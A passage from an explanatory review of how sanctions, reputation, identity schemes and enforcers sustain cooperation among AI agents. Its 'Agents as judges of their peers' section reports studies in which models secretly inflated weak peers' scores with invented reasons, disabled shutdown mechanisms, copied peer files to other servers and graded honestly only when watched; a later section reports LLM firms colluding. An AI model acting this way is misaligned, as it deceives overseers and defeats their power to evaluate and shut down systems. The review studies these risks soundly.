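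Teo also reports that when the program could not find a number in an agent's text reply, it recorded a punishment of zero. Teo therefore treats the measured punishment as a lower bound. The error may have affected contributions too. If the game used the recorded zeros, the agents faced weaker punishment than their peers had chosen. The experiment is good evidence that adding a punishment stage does not automatically reproduce the human result, but much weaker evidence of how agents would respond to a fine they had been warned of.

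### A market with optional fines

Agents that trade do more than contribute to a shared pot, and they can see who cheated them. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a market of 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produces one of three goods and benefits only from consuming the other two, so it has to barter. It can cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. The prompt tells every agent that it has no loyalty to the others and should maximise its own utility, which is its score for consumption minus costs.

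Ng and Shen ran this market for 200 rounds under eight sets of rules. Under one set, an agent could anonymously give up 1 unit of utility to take 3 from any other agent, and the program announced each sanction to the whole market. From round 51, Ng and Shen added programs that always cheat, until they made up 16 of the 34 traders.

The market with voluntary sanctions came last. Its honest agents averaged 685 units of utility over the whole run, compared with 1,209 in a market where agents could only talk. Ng and Shen conclude that each agent left the punishing to the others. CoopEval, the benchmark closest to their study, does not test peer punishment.

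Second-order free-riding alone can't account for that result. If no agent had paid for a sanction, none would have lost anything to sanctions, and the market should have done about as well as the one with only talk. Yet it was far behind in the first 50 rounds, with 189 units against 318, before any of the programmed cheats had arrived. Perhaps the agents did fine one another and destroyed utility, or perhaps the extra option distracted them from trading. The gap may also be due to chance, since Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once. They don't report the number of sanctions, which would help narrow down the explanation. The result is a reason to be wary of adding optional fines to a working market, even though it doesn't establish why they failed.

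### Punishment as an instruction

An operator can write a duty to punish into an agent's prompt instead of leaving the choice to the agent. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, did this with eight agents running on Llama-3-70B. The agents eat out in two groups of four and split the bill equally, so an agent that orders the expensive meal makes the others pay for most of it.

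Each agent's prompt assigned it one of four strategies. A "reluctant cooperator" orders the expensive meal until someone punishes it, and cooperates from then on. An "easy-going cooperator" always orders the cheap meal and never punishes. A "cooperator-punisher" orders the cheap meal and punishes agents that order the expensive one. A "moralist" does the same but also punishes agents that fail to punish, much as in Axelrod's metanorm.

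After each meal, an agent compares its result with that of a randomly chosen agent and may copy the other's strategy. A formula sets the chance of copying, which is 73 percent if the other agent did better by one point and 95 percent if by three. Agents therefore use the language model to decide how to carry out a strategy, but not whether to copy one.

The agents ordered meals exactly as their strategies required and punished very reliably. Whether cooperation lasted depended on who set the penalties. When Warnakulasuriya and colleagues let the language model choose the amounts, reluctant cooperators took over, in one case by the second meal. When they fixed the cost of punishing at 1 and the penalty at 3 or 6, reluctant cooperators died out and punishing strategies replaced them. This agrees with the deterrence condition and suggests that a designer should set the size of a fine instead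 of leaving it to the agents. However, the evidence is thin. There were six simulations of ten meals each, and in a group of eight a few lucky draws can decide which strategy wins.

Agents can also write the rules themselves. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let groups of six agents propose rules every ten turns and adopt them by majority vote. All the agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In one of the three settings, they played a public goods game in which an agent could pay 1 token to take 3 from another. For comparison, Niranjani and colleagues used an automated search to find a good set of rules in advance, then imposed it on the agents.

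In 30 runs across the three settings, the voting agents never proposed that anyone should pay to punish. The search did find such a rule, which told each agent to spend 1 token punishing anyone who contributed less than the maximum. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a self-governing group is reluctant to approve sanctions against its own members.

The paper's claim that the agents never proposed punishment is slightly too broad, because one of the adopted policies it prints is a 5 percent penalty for contributions below a threshold. The agents were willing to declare penalties but didn't assign anyone to impose them, which is second-order free-riding at the stage of writing the rules. This is more striking because the game removed the poorest player every ten rounds, so spending 1 token to reduce a rival's total by 3 could have helped an agent survive.

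The imposed rules scored higher in the public goods game, at 0.47 against 0.38 on a measure that combines productivity, survival and conflict and can't exceed about 0.60. But those rules also required every agent to contribute all 10 of its tokens. If every agent obeys, there is nobody to punish, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the punishment from the effect of the requirement.

The imposed rules also did harm when circumstances changed. Niranjani and colleagues lowered the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.75, so 10 tokens in the pot shrank to 7.5. Agents under the imposed rules kept contributing and scored 0.48. Agents that could see the new multiplier and vote on their own rules scored 0.54, and agents with no rules scored 0.51. Reliable enforcers are dangerous when the rule is wrong, as the experiments on harmful norms among people also found, so someone needs the power to revise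 the rule.

Agents can also be trained to punish, which researchers studied with reinforcement learning before language-model agents became common. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) trained agents that could observe every sanction in their group. Each agent learned from these sanctions to predict which behaviour the group disapproved of, and its training encouraged it to punish accordingly. Dasgupta and Musolesi's comparison of direct and third-party punishment belongs to the same line of work. The designers of these systems built the incentive to punish into the training, whereas a general-purpose language model has whatever tendency to punish its training happened to give it.

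### Why the results conflict

In contrast to the other experiments, *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that language models punish more readily than people do. In its game, one player divides 30 points between itself and a second player. An observer with 10 points can accept the division or give up between 0 and 9 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. The players are anonymous and meet only once, so the observer gains nothing from punishing.

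Liu and colleagues compared 1,017 people with 4,068 agents running on four models. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini agents as for people, and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1 agents. People punished more when the division was more unequal, and less when punishing cost more. The models' punishment rate jumped when the division changed from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high as the divisions became more unequal. The models were also less sensitive to the cost, and GPT-3.5 punished more when it cost more.

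Differences between models can't fully explain the conflict, because DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini each behaved differently in the two games. DeepSeek-V3 punished more often than people did in Liu's game but used about 20 rewards for every punishment in Guzman Piedrahita's. Similarly, o3-mini punished far more than people did in the first game and relied mainly on rewards in the second.

These models had different choices in the two games. An observer in Liu's game can only punish or accept what happened, while an agent in Guzman Piedrahita's game can also reward cooperation. Liu's game also presents a single, obvious act of unfairness and ends before anyone can respond. In a repeated game, the agent has to judge several contributions at once and deal with the consequences of a fine. The reward option seems the most likely cause of the difference, but nobody has yet tested the same models in one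 game with and without it.

Prompts can also change how often agents punish. In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues asked every player to rate how pleasant and how intense its feelings were before deciding. In a further experiment, they left the question out for some players. Asking about feelings increased punishment in both people and agents, and the increase was larger for three of the four models than for people. Some of the models' apparent severity may therefore come from the question, and the ratings don't show that a model feels anything. Ng and Shen's instruction to care only about one's own utility may well have an effect too, but they did not test the market without it.

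The choice of model still makes a large difference within a single game. In Guzman Piedrahita's experiment, GPT-4o hardly ever punished, while o3-mini at high effort punished almost as often as it rewarded. In Teo's experiment, models of different sizes from the same family punished opposite kinds of player. So we can't assume that AI agents in general punish too little or too much. An operator would have to test its model with the prompt and sanctions the model will have in use, and repeat the test whenever it replaces the model.

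Punishment supported cooperation in Warnakulasuriya's restaurant and perhaps under Niranjani's imposed rules, but in both cases someone other than the agents had assigned the duty to punish and set the amounts. Agents that were free to decide rarely used fines in some games and used them badly in others.

### Agents as judges of their peers

Someone must judge an accused agent before it can be sanctioned, and a sympathetic judge can protect it with a false verdict. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, found that language models sometimes act to protect one another from being shut down. All eight models in the study did so in some form, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers told each model only that another model existed and how the two had dealt with each other in the past, and never told it to protect anyone.

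*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, by the journalist Kahn (2026), describes the scenarios, which were set at a fictional AI company. A model had to grade another model's work or manage the files that contained it. If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut the other model down. Some graders raised the scores of weak peers to keep them above the shutdown threshold. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. Other models disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the peer's files to another server.

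In 99.7 percent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with. The behaviour also occurred towards uncooperative peers, but was weaker. The 99.7 percent figure measures sabotage, so a designer can't use it to estimate how often an agent would return a false verdict when grading.

Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, arguing that the peer deserved an appeals process first. An open refusal harms an enforcement scheme much less than a secretly inflated score, because the refusal shows that another judge is needed.

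These results may depend on how the researchers set up the scenarios. Kahn reports that in March 2026 a Google DeepMind team found that earlier cases of models protecting *themselves* came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. The behaviour almost disappeared without such language. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Gemini 3.1 Pro also frequently copied a peer's files when her team ran it in software that companies use to build real agents. Song says her team does not know the cause. It could be role-playing, imitation of stories in the training text, or safety training that taught the models too broad an idea of harm.

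Leniency can weaken peer enforcement by lowering *p*, the chance that a defector pays the fine. When *p* is one half, a fine just above 14 deters an agent from defecting for a gain of 7. If lenient judges clear half of the defectors they would otherwise have convicted, *p* falls to one quarter and the fine has to double.

A harsher penalty could even weaken deterrence. Suppose a fine of 20 is imposed with probability *p* = 0.5, for an expected loss of 10. If a penalty worth 40 makes judges so reluctant to convict that *p* drops to 0.15, the expected loss falls to 6, and breaking the rule for a gain of 7 becomes worthwhile. Nobody has measured whether agents respond this way. The study tested the threat of shutdown, and an agent that protects a peer from deletion might report that peer honestly if the penalty were a small fine or a lower rating.

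A designer can reduce the risk by choosing judges that have never worked with the accused and by not telling them what sanction depends on their verdict. Neither precaution removes the risk entirely, because the models also protected uncooperative peers, and a judge with access to the platform's published rules can infer the likely penalty. Rival agents may instead report competitors that did nothing wrong.

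Some models in the study graded accurately when they believed people were watching but changed the scores when they believed nobody was, so an announced audit could miss a dishonest judge. A better test is to mix work with known faults into the judge's ordinary cases and compare its verdicts when a low score leads to shutdown with its verdicts when a low score has no consequences.

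## Punishing by refusing to deal: retaliation, reputation and shunning

Agents can also punish a defector by no longer cooperating with it, as the highest earners in the experiment by Dreber, Rand and colleagues tended to do. Nobody has to set or collect a fine, and an agent that stops delivering to a cheat saves the cost of delivering. But the threat works only if the defector has future dealings to lose and its future partners react to what it did.

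### Retaliation between two agents

Suppose two agents exchange services every round. Each starts with 1 unit, and an agent that delivers gives up 1 unit while its partner gains 2. If both deliver, each ends the round with 2. If neither delivers, each keeps its 1. If only one delivers, it ends with 0 and its partner with 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because an agent always earns 1 more by withholding, yet both are better off if both deliver than if neither does.

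If the agents meet only once, both withhold. Now suppose that after every round there is a chance *w* that they meet again, and that each follows a strategy called grim trigger, which is to deliver until the partner withholds once and never deliver again after that. Two agents that always deliver earn 2 per round for an average of 1/(1 − *w*) rounds. An agent that withholds in the first round earns 3, and then 1 in each later round, of which there are *w*/(1 − *w*) on average. Delivering is at least as good if

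2/(1 − w) ≥ 3 + w/(1 − w)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*w*, or *w* ≥ 1/2. Cheating gains 1 unit now and loses 1 unit in every later round, so it has no net benefit once the expected number of later rounds is at least one.

This threat is more credible than the threat of a fine that costs the punisher something to impose. Once a partner has stopped delivering for good, an agent that kept delivering would lose 1 unit per round, so it has no reason to leave the punishing to others. Both agents still have an incentive to reconcile, because they would earn twice as much if they started delivering again, and an agent that expects to be forgiven is less deterred from cheating.

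The best-known milder strategy is tit for tat, which delivers in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It won the computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton argued in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) that cooperation based on reciprocity can start among agents that don't cooperate and resist invasion once established. For the payoffs above, tit for tat also deters cheating when *w* is at least one half.

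### How one misread action starts a feud

Both strategies assume that agents see correctly what their partners did. Suppose two agents play tit for tat and both deliver in round 1, but a network fault makes B's delivery look missing to A:

| Round | Agent A | Agent B | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delivers | delivers (A sees nothing) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | withholds | delivers | 3 | 0 |
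| 3 | delivers | withholds | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | withholds | delivers | 3 | 0 |

The two agents now take turns punishing each other, and each earns an average of 1.5 per round instead of 2. Another error may restore cooperation or make both withhold. If they deal with each other for long enough, each averages 1.5 per round however rare the errors are, the same as if both chose by tossing a coin. Under grim trigger, a single error ends cooperation permanently, and each then earns 1 per round.

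Forgiveness shortens the feud. If each agent overlooks one missing delivery in three, a misreading leads to two retaliations on average, and then both deliver again. But forgiveness also makes cheating cheaper. Withholding saves an agent 1 unit and puts the partner's next delivery, worth 2 units, at risk. If partners forgive a fraction *f* of missing deliveries, cheating doesn't pay as long as

2w × (1 − f) ≥ 1

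Agents can forgive up to 44 percent of missing deliveries when the chance of another round is 90 percent, but none when it is 50 percent. Agents that rarely meet again therefore have to be stricter than those that deal with each other often, and they will have more feuds.

Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), built this kind of forgiveness into learning agents. Each agent trains one policy that maximises the two agents' combined reward and another that minimises its partner's reward. It can't see whether its partner is trying to cooperate, so it runs a statistical test on the partner's recent actions. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that detects defection punishes its partner for one episode, then cooperates again. Two such agents learned to cooperate. When one of them met an ordinary selfish learner, the pair ended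 in mutual defection, which protects the agent from exploitation but doesn't make the selfish learner cooperate.

### When partners keep changing

In a large market, a cheated agent may never again meet the one that cheated it, so it may have no chance to retaliate. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even when each member knows only its own experience. In the model, agents meet in random pairs and can't recognise one another. Each agent cooperates until somebody defects on it, and from then on it defects on everyone.

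Suppose ten agents with the payoffs above follow this rule and one of them starts to withhold. After the first round, its partner withholds too. In the next round, those two will probably meet two new partners, and then four agents withhold. On average, all delivery stops in fewer than five rounds, counting the first. The original cheat soon meets agents that withhold from it, although none of them knows what it did. If it never delivers again, it ends up worse off than an honest agent when the chance of another round is above about 0.79, compared with 0.5 in a fixed pair.

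The ten agents together used to earn 20 units per round and now earn 10. Nine of the ten missing units were lost by agents that did not start the trouble. Kandori wrote that under this rule "innocent players will necessarily be punished" and thought that the rule's fragility might explain why such norms are rare.

The threat may not be credible either. An agent cheated in the first round knows that almost everyone else is still cooperating. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that this agent may prefer to keep cooperating, because defecting would speed up the collapse of a community from which it still benefits. Kandori assumed that an agent loses so much by cooperating with a defector that a cheated agent won't risk it. But the loss this requires becomes implausibly large as the community grows.

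Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, found a better answer: an occasional amnesty. After each round, all the agents see the same random number, and they all return to cooperating if it is high enough. Amnesties must be rare enough that cheating still isn't worthwhile, but frequent enough that a cheated agent has little reason to protect the community by not retaliating. Ellison proved that both conditions can hold at once if agents are patient enough. In the ten-agent example with a 95 percent chance of another round, his formula gives an amnesty after about one round in six. He also showed that very patient agents can do without the shared random number.

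Amnesties let cooperation survive occasional mistakes, but only if mistakes are rare across the whole group. If each agent errs in 1 percent of rounds, a group of ten gets through about nine rounds in ten without an error, but a group of a thousand almost never gets through one. Friedman and Resnick note in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that the gains from cooperation in this anonymous game disappear if the population grows while the error rate stays fixed.

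An agent that always defects is more dangerous than one that sometimes errs, because it restarts the collapse after every amnesty. Agent markets are likely to contain some of these, since anyone can run a program that only cheats. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, proved that if each agent has even a small independent chance of being such a "bad type", cooperation is impossible in a large anonymous group, however patient the others are. A selfish agent can imitate a bad type, and will unless one more defector would noticeably reduce everyone's cooperation. In a large group that already contains an unknown number of defectors, one more makes hardly any difference.

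Smaller groups are one solution, but they leave each agent with fewer trading partners. In a simple version of the model, if one agent in 50 is bad, the best group size is on the order of 50. Agents can also recognise one another and share blacklists before they deal. Without such communication, even agents that can recognise one another need to expect on the order of √*N* rounds to cooperate in a group of *N*, because news of a defector spreads slowly. With shared blacklists, they need only expect many more than log *N* rounds. For 10,000 agents, √*N* is 100 and log *N* is about 9, although Sugaya and Wolitzky's results give only orders of magnitude. A blacklist also directs the punishment at the defector, so honest agents can keep trading with one another.

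Permanent blacklisting can discourage agents from sharing what they know about cheating. A cheated agent that has permanently lost a partner has less future trade to protect, so it may prefer to keep quiet and cheat its next partner. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation* (2020), cite research by Ali and Miller that favours temporary exclusion for this reason.

### What a reputation has to record

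Shunning means refusing to deal with an agent because of what it did to others. Researchers call the resulting cooperation indirect reciprocity, as opposed to the direct reciprocity of tit for tat. Kandori proved that a community of patient agents can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members if every agent carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and a fixed rule updates the labels after each deal.

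Who gets punished depends largely on the rule for updating reputations. The simplest rule, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in 1998 under the name image scoring, gives an agent a good mark when it delivers and a bad mark when it doesn't. Suppose Dan has cheated and Carol refuses to deliver to him. She gets a bad mark too, so her next partner may shun her and be shunned in turn. Punishment then spreads to agents that did nothing wrong, much as in Kandori's anonymous community.

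Carol can foresee this, and with the payoffs above she should deliver to Dan. Refusing saves her 1 unit, but if there is another round, the bad mark means she loses the next partner's delivery, worth 2 units. Refusing therefore leaves her worse off whenever *w* is above one half. A bad mark deters cheating under the same condition, so a simple score can't deter agents from cheating honest partners without also deterring them from shunning cheats.

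The economist Robert Sugden had described a remedy in 1986, which is to judge a refusal by the partner's standing:

| What the agent did | Simple score | Rule based on standing |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered to a partner in good standing | good | good |
| Refused a partner in good standing | bad | bad |
| Delivered to a partner in bad standing | good | good (bad in stricter versions) |
| Refused a partner in bad standing | bad | good |

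To apply this rule, Carol's next partner has to know that Dan was in bad standing when she refused him. A complete history would show this, but it would have to include the records of Dan's partners, of their partners, and so on. Storing each agent's standing at the time of every deal is more practical, because nobody has to work it out again.

Friedman and Resnick analyse a rule of this kind. An agent cooperates with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous round, and defects for one round on anyone who broke it. Defecting on an offender counts as following the rule. The offender returns to good standing by cooperating during its punishment. This prevents the feud in the table above, because nobody retaliates for a justified punishment. If 1 percent of actions go wrong, the agents still get at least 98 percent of the gains from full cooperation.

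That result assumes a public and accurate record. If two marketplaces calculate standing differently from the same feedback, as ERC-8004 allows, a refusal that looks justified on one may look like defection on the other. False accusations would also put honest agents in bad standing, so the accusers' reliability matters. A market that records only completed deals avoids mistaking justified refusals for defection, because it doesn't record refusals. The problem returns if the platform ranks agents by how many requests they accept.

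### Agents that start again under a new name

A bad reputation doesn't punish an agent that can discard it. Under Friedman and Resnick's rule, an agent could cheat in every round and register under a new name each time, so that others would treat it as a newcomer. It would earn 3 units per round while honest agents earn 2, and its total advantage would grow the longer the game continued.

According to *Tempting the Agent*, a good reputation increases an agent's temptation to steal, because clients entrust more to an agent with a long, good record. Suppose an agent earns a 5 percent fee each round on the money it handles, could steal half of that money, and would then pay 100 units to set up again. With 200 units in its care, stealing nets nothing, while honest work earns 10. With 1,000 units, stealing nets 400 and honest work earns 50. The thief also loses future fees, but if it can rebuild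 its reputation in fewer than seven rounds, it still earns more than it would have by staying honest.

Honest agents can respond by distrusting all newcomers. In what Friedman and Resnick call the "paying your dues" strategy, established agents sometimes defect on a newcomer, which has to cooperate anyway. A cheat that changes its name would be treated as a newcomer again, so it keeps its name and cooperates. In their examples from early internet trading, sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, and newcomers who traded cards for the game *Magic* had to send theirs first.

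The cost falls on honest newcomers, who can't prove that they are new. Friedman and Resnick proved that no arrangement does substantially better in a large population if names are free and agents occasionally make mistakes. If a fraction *α* of the agents leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the best achievable share of the gains from cooperation is

1 − α/(2 − α)

This is about 95 percent when a tenth of the agents leave each round, and about 89 percent when a fifth leave. The loss is modest in a stable market, but agents that operators create for a single task would spend much of their existence as newcomers.

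An entry fee also deters agents from cheating and re-entering, but without the wasted deals, since the money only changes hands. However, a fee high enough to deter rich operators shuts out poor ones. Suppose agents stay for ten rounds on average and cooperation is worth 1 unit per round, so an entrant can expect to gain 10. A poor operator will pay at most 10 to enter. If money matters only a hundredth as much to a rich operator, the fee must be at least 100 to deter it from cheating once for an extra unit and re-entering, and the poor operator won't pay that much.

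Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given market or forum. An intermediary checks who is applying but certifies the new name without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the signature comes through onto the letter inside. The intermediary knows that the person has a name in that market, but not which one. It could guess by watching which new name appears next, unless people wait before using theirs. People can also join under an ordinary name, but others have good reason to distrust anyone who does.

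### Identifiers for AI agents

Recent proposals would give AI agents IDs to which a record of their behaviour could be attached. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that counterparties could demand an ID before dealing with an agent. An ID could also link an agent to the sub-agents it creates, which would stop it from cheating through a sub-agent with a clean record. Ordinary access tokens can't make this link or connect an agent's behaviour towards different counterparties.

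Shunning needs a limit on how many identities one operator can have, and somebody has to check who the operators are to enforce it. Unique identifiers alone don't provide that limit. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers that software generates cryptographically, because they are unique worldwide without any central provider. But an operator can generate a thousand of them and drop any that acquires a bad record. The paper also describes partial identifiers, such as a software version, which several agents may share. Shunning a version would be harder to escape, but it would also punish every honest agent that runs the same release.

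Such checks threaten privacy. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that the traceability needed for audits also lets others follow a user's agent across services and build a detailed profile of the user. An agent that books medical appointments and buys medicines could reveal its user's illness. The paper suggests cryptographic proofs that let an agent show, for example, that it has permission to read medical data without revealing its identity. Such proofs don't support reputation, however, because partners can't shun an agent unless they can connect its present request with its past conduct. Friedman and Resnick's identifiers are a compromise. They make conduct traceable within one market but not across several, so a cheat expelled from one market can start afresh in the next.

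Identity schemes carry other risks for honest operators. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users, or could steal them. If a thief cheats under a stolen ID, the bad record goes to the ID's owner. Identity checks may also keep out small operators that can't afford them, as entry fees do. In late 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that identity schemes for agents were at an early stage and that it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale.

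According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), most of these schemes make agents accountable by revealing who is behind them to a platform, a counterparty or the public. The paper argues that this isn't necessary, citing China's national identity layer for agents, which uses "split-knowledge binding". In computer security, split knowledge means dividing a secret so that no single party holds all of it. This could protect operators from routine exposure while still letting someone trace a serious offender. But it relies on national infrastructure, and agents that trade across borders may have no identity authority in common.

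## Handing enforcement to specialists, automatic rules or contracts

Shunning leaves punishment to whichever agents the offender meets next. A group can instead pay someone to punish, or have software impose the sanction, so that no agent has to volunteer. But whoever collects the money or runs the software then holds a power the other agents lack.

### A fund that every agent pays into

Suppose each of the ten agents with the common pot also pays 1 unit per round into a fund, which hires an enforcer to fine defectors. Under full cooperation, each agent now ends a round with 29 units instead of 30. The fund costs the group 10 units per round even if nobody defects, whereas agents that punish one another spend nothing in such a round. In return, one enforcer responds to defections that several volunteers, or none, might otherwise have punished.

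In pool punishment, agents pay into a fund that punishes those that don't contribute to the common pot. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, compared it with peer punishment in a model where agents copy strategies that earn more. Pool punishment won only if the fund also punished agents that didn't pay into it. Without that penalty, an agent that contributes to the pot but not to the fund earns 1 unit more than agents that contribute to both. Others copy it, the fund runs out of money, and peer punishment takes over.

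A fund at least makes these second-order free-riders easy to find, because its accounts show who has paid even when nobody has defected. Under peer punishment, an agent that would never punish looks like any other until somebody defects, which is why Axelrod's metanorm decayed once defections became rare.

The penalty for not paying has to exceed the payment, as the deterrence condition implies. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, simulated agents on a square grid, where paying into the fund cost 1 unit and every offender was always fined. In one set of simulations, agents that skipped the payment owed half the fine for defecting. The agents that paid died out when the full fine was 1.99, but the non-payers died out when it was 2.01, because half of 2.01 is just over 1. Perc attributes this abrupt change to the simplifying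 assumption that punishment is unconditional, so a real fund would probably fail more gradually.

Agents who contributed to the pot but did not pay into the fund threatened it more than defectors did. Under favourable conditions, the fund could cover its costs with up to half the population defecting, but it could not do so with even a small share of these non-payers.

People seem willing to accept such an arrangement. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, let people choose between peer punishment and pool punishment. Most chose pool punishment if it also punished those who didn't pay into the pool, even though they had to pay for it when nobody defected.

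A punishment fund is harder to start than to maintain. According to Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014), in *Sanctions as honest signals*, pool punishment can evolve only if agents can opt out of the joint project or if their visible investment in a sanctioning body works as a signal. The freedom to opt out is rarely enough in very large populations, but *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment* (2015) found that a matching fund that rewards cooperators can get pool punishment started, after which the rewards disappear.

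An agent marketplace could skip this stage by charging every agent a registration fee, but only if it has an owner who can turn away agents that don't pay. The members could also vote for a fund, but *Punishment institutions selected and sustained through voting and learning* warns that such an institution may not survive if the voters aren't the same group that shares the public good. If agents on one platform paid to protect a resource that agents on five platforms use, they would have good reason to vote the fee down.

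### Who disciplines the enforcer

A hired enforcer might keep its fee and punish nobody. Acemoglu and Wolitzky modelled a group in which ordinary members produce benefits for everyone, while an enforcer produces none but can harm offenders at some loss to itself. If the enforcer is effective enough, the group cooperates most when only the enforcer punishes offenders. It punishes an offender once, as harshly as it is willing to, and everyone then returns to cooperating. If it fails to punish, all the members stop cooperating for good, and the enforcer loses all the benefits of their cooperation.

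Deterrence can weaken if the members punish offenders as well as the enforcer. To see why, suppose the enforcer and each member gain 1 unit per round from the other members' cooperation, and each round counts for 10 percent less than the one before. All future rounds together are then worth 9 units, so the enforcer will give up as many as 9 units on a punishment to keep the cooperation going. If the offender loses 3 units for each unit the enforcer gives up, the offender can lose up to 27.

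Now suppose the members also respond to every offence by withholding cooperation for three rounds. This costs the offender another 2.4 units, but it costs the enforcer 2.4 units too, even if it does its job. The enforcer has only 6.6 units of future gains left to protect, so it will spend no more than that. Its punishment now costs the offender 19.7, and the offender's total loss falls from 27 to 22.1:

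| Offender's loss per unit the enforcer spends | Total loss, enforcer alone | Total loss with members also withholding for three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 22.1 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove more generally that a group does best to leave punishment to the enforcer if each unit of the enforcer's effort always does the offender at least one unit of harm. If the enforcer is less effective, members should also withhold some cooperation.

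The argument depends on members withholding cooperation from everyone at once. If they can shun the offender alone, the enforcer keeps most of its gains, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that a weak enforcer is best combined with such shunning. Agents with reliable identities could therefore use both. In an anonymous market, where the only possible boycott also harms honest agents, a boycott may weaken a good enforcer.

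Specialists also make cooperation less fragile. In Kandori's anonymous community, one mistaken defection is enough to start a collapse. With an enforcer, cooperation collapses only if an agent errs and the enforcer then fails to respond correctly. If each error independently has a 1 percent chance, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. But the enforcer no longer produces anything, so a small group does better without one if the enforcer would be ineffective and the members care little about the future.

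For AI agents, this suggests paying an enforcement firm a share of the market's trade. A firm on a fixed fee loses nothing when cooperation declines, unless its customers can cancel, and a firm that earns money from each fine has a reason to convict honest agents. The agents must also be able to see whether the firm punished an offender, or they won't know when to withdraw.

Withdrawal is a poor defence against an enforcer that abuses its power. In the ten-agent example, full cooperation leaves each agent 20 units better off than universal defection, so an enforcer could take almost that much from each agent every round before they would all gain by withdrawing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that enforcers might expropriate, but do not model this separately. They also discuss a hierarchy in which senior enforcers discipline junior ones, and only those at the top answer to the community.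 Mass withdrawal is then needed less often, but the enforcers at the top are as hard to restrain as before.

### Sanctions that software imposes

When a program enforces the rules, no agent has to be rewarded for punishing. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic enforcement in a simulated market where two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two products. Each round, the firms decide how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. The firms can collude by dividing the market. Each cuts its output of one product and leaves that product to its rival, so each firm ends up close to a monopoly on one product. The rule against collusion protects buyers, and the firms break it by cooperating with each other.

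The researchers wrote the rule and its sanctions into a public file, which they call a governance graph. It lists the statuses a firm can have (active, warned, fined, suspended and, on the way back to good standing, credited) and every permitted change from one status to another. Enforcement then takes two programs:

1. The "Oracle" examines the public record of outputs and market shares. It looks for firms that change output in step, stop varying their output relative to each other, dominate a product, or specialise in one. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model.
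2. If the figures cross a threshold, the Oracle opens a case. The "Controller" checks that the file permits the proposed sanction for a firm with that status, then imposes it and records it in a log that nobody can edit afterwards.

A first offence brings a warning. Fines then rise from 35 to 75 to 100 percent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a firm that persists can be barred from producing for several rounds. Two consecutive rounds of improvement earn a credit that reduces a later penalty. Every round, each firm's prompt includes a notice explaining its current status and how to recover from it.

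Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this regime with one that had no rules and one in which the prompt merely forbade collusion. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each regime. They graded collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing the firms' market shares and specialisation with those of firms that compete independently:

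| | No rules | Written ban only | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had little effect, and the GPT-5 Mini pair colluded more with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). The governance graph reduced collusion in all six pairings.

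This effect came from actual sanctions as well as the threat of them. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It imposed nearly five fines per run, which means many firms broke the rule, paid and then changed their behaviour. The fines themselves account for part of the fall in profit.

If collusion raises a firm's profit from 80 to 100 per round, then under the deterrence condition a fine of 35 percent deters the firm only when the chance of punishment is above 57 percent. A fine of 75 percent deters it whenever that chance is above 27 percent.

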